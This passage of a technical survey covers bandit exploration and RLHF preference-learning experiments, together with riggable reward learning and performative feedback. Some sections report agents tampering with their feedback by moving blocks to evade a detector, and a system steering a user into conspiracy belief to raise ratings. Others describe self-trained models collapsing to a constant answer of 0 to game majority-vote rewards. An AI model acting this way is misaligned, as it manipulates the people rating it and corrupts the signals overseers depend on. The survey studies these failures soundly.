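Thompson Sampling should fail for the same reason, although Shah and colleagues did not analyse it. Suppose α = 1, A has had no successes yet, and B succeeds 80% of the time with the audience it has attracted. Each failure of A makes the wait for its next play five times longer, and during that wait the share of users who like A falls to about a fifth of its previous level. A's chance of a first success therefore shrinks geometrically from one play to the next. The sum of these chances is finite, so there is a positive probability that A never succeeds.

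Balanced Exploration always plays the arm with the fewest successes until every arm has slightly more than order ln T successes, then commits to the arm that needed the fewest plays. This keeps the audience balanced while the agent learns, and regret grows at the lowest possible rate up to a slowly growing factor. In simulations with success rates of 0.5 and 0.3 and α = 1, Balanced Exploration did well without careful tuning, while random exploration did about as badly as UCB.

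*Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) studies another case where plays change rewards, in which an arm's expected reward never falls as the agent plays it more. Its regret bounds depend on how many plays the best arm needs before its average reward overtakes the others'. In that setting, the agent should persist with an improving arm. In the example with habit, B's approval also rises with use, but its true value does not. The agent cannot tell from the labels alone whether the answers are getting better or people are getting used to them.

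*Influential Bandits* (2025) models settings where playing one arm can change the rewards of others, which earlier models mostly exclude. Such effects can make the problem worse. Suppose flattering answers (B) make plain ones (A) seem cold, so A's approval falls by 10 percentage points times B's share. B then overtakes A once B's share exceeds 40%, and an agent that starts by playing both arms equally often already gives B a 50% share.

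### Performative feedback

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts. For instance, a forecast of travel times diverts drivers, which changes the travel times. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, measure a model's loss on the data that result from deploying it. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data after developers deploy model θ. The model's performative risk is

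PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

and performative regret is the total excess over the model with the lowest performative risk.

Repeated retraining, as in online RLHF, does not generally minimise this regret. It may converge to a stable point, meaning a model that is optimal for the data it produces, but another model may do better on the data that model would produce. In the habit example, always playing A is stable even though always playing B would earn more approvals.

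The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues uses the fact that a deployment yields whole data points and not just a score. Developers can compute how any other model would have performed on the same data. That estimate is wrong only to the extent that the other model would have shifted the data differently, and an assumed limit ε on how fast the data shift with the model bounds this error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, identifies this as the key insight: exploring one model also bounds the risk of others. The algorithm can therefore rule out bad models without deploying anything similar. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order

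√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

where L measures how sharply the loss depends on the data and d is a measure of how many models are nearly optimal. With d = 10, Lε = 0.1 and 100,000 deployments, this comes to about 5,900, ignoring constants. The bound for a standard bandit algorithm also depends on how sharply the loss varies with the model itself. If that adds 1 to the 0.1, the figure is about 41,000.

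The theorem assumes that the data respond only to the current model, so it does not cover habits that build up over time. Developers also need to know the loss function. If they use disapproval as the loss, minimising performative regret leads the agent to B, as minimising policy regret does.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. They define two conditions under which the agent cannot steer what it learns:

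- *Uninfluenceable*: the environment fixes the probability of each reward function, and the agent's history is only evidence about the environment. Formally, P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | history), where the sum runs over the possible environments μ.
- *Unriggable*: the expected reward function that the agent will learn is the same whatever policy it follows.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can be influenceable. The original bandit is uninfluenceable because its success rates are facts about the arms. The example with habit is riggable because B's expected estimate depends on how often the agent plays B.

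Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if the parent says "banker", and becoming a doctor earns 1 if the parent says "doctor".

| What the child believes about the answers | Learning process | What the choice of parent does |
|---|---|---|
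| Both parents will give the same answer, but the child does not know which | uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | unriggable but influenceable | It can change the answer but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | riggable | It determines the child's reward function |

In the riggable case, suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. A child who maximises the learned reward still asks her, because asking her allows a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father allows only 1. Asking the father would have been better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to a guaranteed loss of this kind.

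A riggable process can also lead an agent to avoid learning. In the grid-world version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but until it asks, its reward function is an even mixture of the reward functions for the two careers. It therefore avoids its parents and goes for the banker's money, which is worth 4.9 under the mixture but −0.1 under the correct reward function. Going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

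An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess agent plays, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent should make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Similarly, the labels invented by the agent in the earlier example did not change any arm's expected estimate, but no outside fact determined the final estimates.

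Thompson Sampling drifts to B only through chance in the early rounds, not by choosing actions to influence its feedback. An agent that planned over all 100,000 rounds and correctly predicted people's reactions would choose B every time to gain the extra 5,000 approvals.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest learning what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In the habit example, the agent would learn how people with no exposure to B judge its answers, so the rates would be 0.9 and 0.8 again and the original theorem would apply. Developers can't observe these judgements directly, but they could approximate them by asking people who have rarely used the system. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running.

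### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. An action that inflates ratings therefore gains no advantage over other actions by doing so.

The proofs assume that corruption adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the supervisor is judging. Suppose the true ratings are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, and that a B answer puts the user in a good mood, which adds 0.15 to any rating given in that round. An agent that asks about the answer it just gave records 0.90 for A and 0.95 for B. If it instead chooses which answer to ask about independently of the one it gives, and gives B answers half the time, the good mood adds 0.075 to both ratings on average.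 The agent then records 0.975 for A and 0.875 for B, which preserves the true gap of 0.1.

Under this assumption, Uesato and colleagues prove that their policy-gradient version makes the same update on average as it would with uncorrupted ratings. In their Q-learning version, which estimates a value for each action, the differences between estimates converge to the true differences in approval. Neither result gives a regret bound.

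The guarantee does not cover the habit example, because the agent's influence there raises approval of B only. Once the agent has mostly played B, people approve of B answers 95% of the time, even when the agent asks about them separately. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings self-aggrandizing, and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also assume that the supervisor's uncorrupted approval is accurate, which may be harder to achieve when the supervisor must judge actions the agent never carries out.

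The method was tested in a 3D game where the agent collects apples and can change its recorded feedback by moving blocks. A pretrained network supplied the approval ratings in place of people.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Policy gradient, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
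| Policy gradient, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, because the approval agents maximise only the next rating and so have no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling then brought tampering down to the level of the agent with secure feedback. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways that the detector missed.

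### Which preferences should count

The habit example assumes that B's true value stays at 0.8 while its approval rises. Labels can change without any change in what people want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) designs interfaces that alter people's stated preferences without changing their underlying reward function. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) finds in a human study that people's stated preferences depend on what they believe the agent can do. But if people who have read many B answers have come to value them more, the agent that settled on B may not have made a mistake.

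*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind they could reach. It calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under all of them. In its main example, an AI system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories that would make him a believer. Bob would originally rate the first exposure at −100, but as a believer he would rate each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

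Changing the story can change people's intuitions about the right answer even if the mathematics stays the same, for instance if the influence is a change that most people would welcome. The formal model therefore can't always determine which preferences should count. The paper compares eight possible rules and finds a weakness in each. The middle column of the table applies the rules to the habit example, assuming that people's approval reflects what they value at the time.

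| Preferences that count | Best arm in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those at each moment | B | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Those at the end | B | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| Those at the start | A | Locks in views that people might have good reason to revise |
| Those people would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping people improve their views |
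| Those at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | A | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | A, or B once its share passes two thirds | Still allows influence that pays off at once |
| One set chosen as correct | depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
| All of them, acting only if none prefers inaction | either | Often permits only inaction |

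A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan slow manipulation, but it also ignores delayed harms. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and reduces trust later, so a system with a longer horizon may avoid it. The paper proves that in a simple class of problems with two reward functions, a system that maximises ratings as people give them will influence people if doing so raises their average rating and the horizon is long enough.

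The last rule in the table is the one the paper proposes. Among the policies that score at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function, it picks one that cannot be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. In the example, A and B both qualify if giving no answer is worth nothing, so the rule does not choose between them. Thompson Sampling's regret therefore depends on which preferences are used to measure it. If the agent settles on B, its regret is close to 10,000 under people's initial preferences and close to zero under the preferences they end up with.

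## Experiments with outside labels: does Thompson-style exploration help language models learn preferences?

When an outside judge supplies the labels, an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the reward can often train a language model with fewer labels, in the best cases about a tenth as many. Pure Thompson Sampling keeps responses good during learning, but its comparisons are less informative, and another rule usually trains a better model. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated judges, and some recent tests found no gain over choosing pairs of responses at random.

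### A posterior made of small networks

For reward models with billions of parameters, the usual substitute for an exact posterior is an ensemble. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built theirs as follows:

1. Pass the prompt and response through a pretrained language model, and keep the list of numbers that its last layer produces.
2. Attach ten small networks, called heads, with different random starting weights. Each turns the list into a reward.
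3. Train every head on the same comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from its own starting weights.
4. To draw a reward model, pick a head at random.

Training makes the heads agree where there are many relevant labels. Elsewhere they disagree, because the penalty keeps them near their different starting points. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this design an epistemic neural network, a network with an extra random input (here, the number of the head) that selects one plausible reward function.

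As a check, they compared the ensemble with a single reward model. Both predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several choices jointly, which requires modeling how errors are correlated. The ensemble is still a coarse approximation of the posterior. If none of its ten heads ranks a response first, Thompson Sampling cannot select that response as the best, whereas an exact posterior would normally leave a small chance.

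*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) replaces the reward model with an ensemble of policies. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, each policy implies a reward function for which it would be optimal. Each policy trains on its own random reweighting of the data, and the agent picks a policy at random for each response. The policies share most of their weights, so 16 of them add only 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to memory. The method greatly reduced the data needed for protein and molecule design, but these tasks have directly computed scores, so the results do not cover learning from preferences.

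### Which two responses to compare

Suppose a language model has written three responses to a prompt, and four heads give them these invented rewards:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| R | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Double Thompson Sampling* draws two heads and takes the top-ranked option from each, redrawing the second head if the options are the same. No head ranks R first here, so the method always compares P with Q.

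*Infomax* picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most between heads. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Q's predicted chance of beating R ranges from 69% to 96%, while P's chance of beating Q ranges only from 45% to 55%, so Infomax compares Q with R. The label provides a lot of information about R's reward but little about which response is best.

A third rule combines the two by choosing the first response with a Thompson draw, then pairing it with the opponent for which the heads' predictions of the result differ most. In the example, it compares P or Q with R.

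Wu and Liu's original double Thompson Sampling lets the agent compare the best arm with itself, but the language-model version in these experiments requires two different responses. Even an agent that knew the best response would have to pair it with another one, so its regret would grow linearly unless the other response was equally good.

### The 2024 experiment

Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, write 100 candidate responses to each prompt. An exploration scheme chose two of them. A simulated judge built on the larger Gemini Pro then scored both and sampled the winner using the Bradley-Terry probability.

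Gemini Nano itself never changed. To answer a test prompt, the agent generated another 100 candidates and returned the one with the highest learned reward. Its win rate was the average probability that the judge would prefer this response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reports that double Thompson Sampling did best of the four schemes, averaged over five runs. It needed only about a tenth of the 30,000 labels that random pairs used to reach the same win rate. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of poor responses. Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty, was the best of the methods with a single reward model but needed many more labels than double Thompson Sampling.

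One test prompt shows a possible reason. The judge preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but both agents at some point predicted that it would favor the second. The double Thompson Sampling agent was still uncertain about this prediction and later corrected it. The Boltzmann agent was still wrong after 40,000 labels, much like the greedy bandit agent that settles on B.

All the win rates eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues blame the limited capacity of the reward models, but the fixed language model also caps the win rates, since the agent can't give a better response than the best of its 100 candidates.

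### Good responses or good training data

In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the language model as well. Their agent, SEA, learned to summarise Reddit posts, starting from models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. An ensemble of 20 heads selected from 20 candidate summaries per post, and a separate reward model acted as judge. SEA then trained the language model directly on the preferred and rejected summaries, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a similar method.

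SEA reached the same win rates as ordinary online training with between a fifth and a half as many outside labels. After the first 1,000 samples, SEA's own ensemble supplied about 30% of the labels used to train the language model. When Liu and colleagues tested exploration and the ensemble's labels separately, exploration helped by itself and the ensemble's labels helped further. They kept the ensemble's labels out of the reward model's training data, so the reward model's errors could not reinforce themselves as in the Pólya urn.

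They also distinguished two goals. A company that learns while serving users needs both responses to be good, as in a regret problem. A company that pays annotators can show them poor responses, provided that the final model improves. The smallest model gave these rankings:

| How the agent picks the pair | Responses during learning | Final model for a given number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | best | worst |
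| Thompson draw, then the most uncertain opponent | middle | best |
| Greatest uncertainty (infomax) | worst | middle |

The middle column is the closest these experiments come to measuring regret. Double Thompson Sampling came first there, as the theory suggests. It came last in the other column because it tends to compare two similarly good responses. Such comparisons provide less information, and DPO also makes smaller updates from them.

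This ranking seems to conflict with Dwaracherla and colleagues' 2024 finding that double Thompson Sampling reached a higher final win rate than infomax. The difference may arise because their language model was fixed. An agent that only has to pick the best of 100 candidates mainly needs to rank the top few correctly, but to improve the language model, it also needs clear examples of what to avoid.

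In most of these tests, the judge always chose the response with the higher score. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a less consistent judge, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. The learning curves became noisier, and two rival exploration methods changed rank relative to ordinary online training, but SEA still performed best.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts, including writing, coding and mathematics. They used batches of 64 prompts and collected one comparison per prompt. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

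A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. Its developers had trained it on real human feedback, and it drew each choice with the Bradley-Terry probability. The study compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | When training happens | Pair sent to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the original model | once, after all labels are in | two random responses |
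| Periodic | the most recently trained model | from scratch every 400 batches | two random responses |
| Online | the current model | after every batch | two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | the current model | after every batch | the two out of 16 with the most uncertain result |

The information-directed algorithm has an ensemble of 100 members. Each member sums the outputs of two small networks, one that keeps its random starting weights and one that learns from the labels. The ensemble increases the number of parameters by well under 5%. For each of the 120 possible pairs, the agent computes the variance of the predicted win probability across the ensemble, and sends the judge the pair with the highest variance.

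One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the judge's choice would show which answer it considers right.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this algorithm matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's.

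### Why this is not Thompson Sampling

The information-directed algorithm is infomax with a language model that keeps improving. Unlike Thompson Sampling, it selects pairs of responses based only on how uncertain the result is, so it may choose two that are probably both poor.

An equivalent rule would do badly in the running example. Suppose the agent sees the 0-or-1 rewards directly and always plays the arm whose success rate it is less sure of. B's results vary more than A's, so the agent would play B in about 64% of rounds to keep the two posteriors equally wide. Its regret would be about 6,400 over 100,000 rounds, compared with about 26 for the leading term of Thompson Sampling's regret.

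This does not count against infomax in the DeepMind study, which scored only the trained model's responses to new prompts. The responses sent to the judge during training affected the score only through what the agent learned. Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson Sampling, so the study cannot show which of the two would train the better model at this scale.

### The collapse of online training

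Earlier online methods improved for a while, but their win rates fell sharply as training continued. The usual remedies are to go back to an earlier version of the model or to lower the learning rate. In the DeepMind experiments, a small change to the update rule gave a higher win rate than either remedy.

The language model learns from the reward model's predictions. For a response y and an alternative y′, the training signal is

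P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 + ε.

A positive signal makes y more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so both responses get a signal. If one response has a predicted 70% chance of winning, its signal starts at +0.2 and its opponent's at −0.2. The algorithm then adds a small positive number ε, the "affirmative nudge", to both. If ε is 0.05, for example, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15.

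Asghari and colleagues found that the nudge, which makes positive signals slightly stronger than negative ones, prevents the collapse, but they don't explain why. A plausible reason is that a negative signal makes the judged text less likely without favoring any particular alternative, so repeated negative signals can move probability to text that nobody has judged. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a moving average of its recent versions.

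### How much of the gain comes from exploring

The tenfold figure compares the information-directed algorithm with the offline one, so it includes the benefit of training online. It also includes the nudge, which the offline and periodic algorithms lack. The fairest test of exploration compares the information-directed and online algorithms, which differ only in the ensemble and the choice of pair.

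Asghari and colleagues plot both curves and conclude that online training and exploration each bring large gains, but they don't give a separate number for either. The best available estimate of the gain from exploration is Liu and colleagues' factor of two to five over ordinary online training, but that also includes the benefit of the ensemble's own labels.

The frequently quoted thousandfold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the formula

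win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each algorithm, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. By extrapolation, the information-directed algorithm with one million labels would match offline training with one billion. This takes the first curve to about five times the largest number of labels tested, and the second to 5,000 times.

The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The gain would have to rise a hundredfold, from about 10 to 1,000, while the number of labels rises only fiftyfold, from 20,000 to one million. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If the information-directed algorithm levelled off, as every method did in the 2024 experiment, the gain could be much smaller. If only offline training levelled off, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the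 gain would be infinite.

### Replications and null results

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, reran SEA on Llama and Qwen models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, with three runs for each. SEA again had higher win rates than ordinary online training with the same number of labels. Their own method, AERO, did somewhat better than SEA. It uses the judge's labels only for prompts where the heads disagree on the best response, and the ensemble's labels for the rest. Like SEA, it trains the reward model only on the judge's labels.

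AERO also discards pairs that look nearly even, roughly those with a predicted win probability between 29% and 71%. That would exclude the comparison between A and B in the running example, where A wins 52.5% of the time. The filter saves labels, since telling A and B apart takes thousands of comparisons, but the agent may never learn which is better.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that double Thompson Sampling can be worse than random choice. For each prompt, they chose one pair of responses from a pool generated by 30 open-weight language models and had a large language model judge it. They used each method's dataset to train a new language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, with benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

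| How the pair is chosen | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson Sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large against small Qwen model, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson Sampling found good responses, but it often paired two strong ones, which left little difference to learn from. The reversed version pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another. It keeps Thompson Sampling's randomness but not its low regret, because half the responses are deliberately poor.

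The method in the last row of the table needs no labels, because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better. It produced the best language model but by far the worst reward model. The results also depend on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, random choice and double Thompson Sampling both did well on large datasets.

Other tests found little benefit from choosing pairs actively. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with an active method in online DPO, using models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, including GPT-5 models. The active method did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that the current model's responses are already varied enough for random pairs to work well.

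Their active method selects the prompts on which the language model's outputs vary most, then chooses response pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. It has no posterior over reward models, so the result doesn't directly contradict the gains from ensembles. Earlier results for methods of this kind were also mixed. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), a similar method did well on a Gemma model but did worse than random choice on Llama-2. The paper's own method beat the alternatives on both models.

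### What a simulated judge leaves out

None of these language-model experiments collected new choices from human raters during training. The simulated judges in the two DeepMind studies satisfy several assumptions of the proofs by construction. Each choice is an independent draw, the judge's scoring never changes, and the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model that the agent also assumes. The agent still faces some misspecification, because the judge is a much larger model whose scores the agent may not be able to reproduce exactly.

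The same judge also evaluates the final model. If the judge favours long or flattering answers, a model that learns to produce them scores higher, so the studies cannot detect the kind of bias that makes true regret linear.

Real raters are less regular. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human judgements and found inconsistencies that leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The usual approach, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), instead treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference.

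*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection using crowd-sourced human preferences on simulated control tasks, such as moving a robot hand. No method learned to predict the preferences well, and none did better with active than with random selection. This may be partly because the methods assumed a single annotator. The result may not carry over to language models.

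A model's win rate can also rise while its accuracy falls. When Oh and colleagues trained models to be harmless with a weak judge, win rates often exceeded 90%, but accuracy on standard benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10%. This happened with both randomly and actively selected pairs. Active selection largely prevented the drop in accuracy on one small model, but not consistently across models. Win rate per label measures how quickly an agent learns to produce answers its judge prefers, and a more efficient agent will also find the judge's mistakes with fewer labels.

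## Experiments with self-generated rewards: models trained on their own judgements or on approval they can shape

Language models that learn from their own judgements often improve at first, sometimes as fast as models that learn from correct labels. With longer training, many get worse while the reward they give themselves keeps rising. Training against a fixed reward model or users' approval can fail in a similar way. None of the experiments below uses Thompson Sampling, so they test the assumptions about feedback, not the algorithm.

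### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. After that, the model supplied every preference label. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and the team used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest.

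| Model | Training data added | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,830 seed examples | 78.7% | 9.9% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 3,964 self-judged pairs | 80.4% | 15.4% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 6,942 self-judged pairs | 81.7% | 20.4% | 57.7% |

In the Pólya urn, labels that the agent draws from its own predictions leave its estimates unchanged on average. Here, however, the model's grading improved slightly without new human labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at one also gets better at the other.

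The evidence that the answers improved is mixed. GPT-4 judged the wins and may have favoured the later models' answers for their length, since answers became 2.3 times as long. The researchers also preferred the later models in their own blind comparison on 50 prompts. Training also relied partly on outside judgement, because the team used Claude 2, another company's model, to decide when to stop each round.

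Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested how accurate a model's own grades have to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for three rounds to give safe answers, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as an independent judge. To make the model's grades less accurate, they flipped some of the correct ones at random. GPT-5 scored answer quality at 89.9% before training.

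| Initial agreement between the model's grades and GPT-5's | Answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no flips) | 92.2% |
| 80.6% | 90.2% |
| about 76% | 83.8% |
| 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 17.0% | 11.6% |

Most of the damage at 72.1% agreement came from changes in the judge. The first update lowered quality by only about half a point. Quality then fell by another 12.8 points, for a total loss of 13.3, when the model kept grading with its latest weights, but by only 0.1 when the researchers froze the judge. The flipped labels did little harm directly, but they made the model a worse judge, which then produced worse labels. The urn has the same feedback from early labels to later ones. The level of agreement needed for improvement varied with the model and the task.

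### Learning from the majority answer

Maths problems with a single final answer allow a simpler self-generated label. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded the solutions that reached it, so training used no outside labels.

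They trained separately on three sets of problems. Peak accuracy on other maths competitions was about double the starting level. For two of the sets, the peak matched the one reached by training on the true answers. For the hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 problems, it was 75% of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually gave.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse how this training changes a model's answers to a single problem. Under the penalised objective from the theory of RLHF, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an answer with reward 1 by exp(η), relative to answers with reward 0. If the same answer wins every vote, its odds keep growing. Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% probability and the right one at 35%, and each update doubles the odds of the majority answer. After ten updates, the wrong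 answer is above 99.8% and the right one is below 0.1%.

He et al. conclude that the model converges to its initial majority answer. Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes the model more likely to give that answer. Strictly, convergence also requires that the updates not shrink too quickly, or that answer's probability could level off below 1.

Majority voting is therefore less likely than the urn to recover from a wrong start, because the vote always favours the current leading answer, while the urn sometimes produces the less likely label. If training on one problem did not affect the others, accuracy would rise to the share of problems on which the leading answer was right at the start, and then stay there.

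Results from training on single problems mostly fit this account. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. But when models train on many problems together, their accuracy can end up above or below the predicted level.

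### How wrong labels can still help

*TTRL* (2025) applies majority voting to the test questions themselves, without their answers, and reports higher accuracy than the model's initial majority vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that majority-vote accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 66.4% to 85.2% in one TTRL run.

Wilson and colleagues attribute such gains to the model using the same weights for every problem. In the batches of 64 to 128 problems they measured, a problem's own label caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems caused the rest. If the wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, and the correct labels determine the direction of the update.

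To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated how different labels for the same responses would change a model's weights. The last column of the table shows how closely the direction of the average update matches that of the update from true labels. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means they are partly opposite. Values slightly above 1 come from sampling error.

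| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Agreement with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, flipped at random | 31% | 1.04 |
| True labels, flipped according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels, flipped according to length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

If a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its size with correct labels. When ε is 20%, it is 60% of that size.

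The length rule instead marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, as a rater who prefers brevity might. Because these errors all favor shorter responses, larger batches don't average them out. As in the bandit proofs, such systematic errors mislead the learner rather than just slowing it down as random errors do.

Wilson and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 steps. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems outside the training set. Afterwards it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation in the vote would produce. The urn cannot produce such a gain, because nothing learned about one arm carries over to the others.

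True labels still worked better than self-generated ones. On a benchmark of 500 problems, majority-vote accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with self-generated labels and to 84.5% with true ones. The accuracy of single answers rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with self-generated labels and 26.2 with true ones. Self-training therefore mainly helped the model give its majority answer more consistently. Some of the gain may not depend on the labels, since Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

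Drawing more answers per problem makes the majority vote less random, but it does not help if the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that such an error generally can't be identified without outside supervision. The bandit agent has the same difficulty when it tries to infer an unknown feedback channel from the labels alone.

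### When self-training collapses

A model can also guarantee itself a unanimous vote by always giving the same answer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward it gave itself jumped. By then it was ending its solutions with nearly the same answer to every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all of the model's attempts agreed.

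The convergence theorem does not cover this outcome, since 0 was probably not the initial majority answer to either question. The theory of influenceable feedback fits better, because the model's answers determine the vote and it can raise its reward by changing which answer counts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

He and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues both studied what affects the timing:

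| Condition | Little or no collapse | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training problems | 32 or 128, over 600 steps | 512 or more, over 600 steps |
| Difficulty | Easiest third of DAPO, over three passes | All of DAPO, after 400 to 600 steps |
| Earlier training of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | Already trained on worked solutions | Base model, by step 200 |
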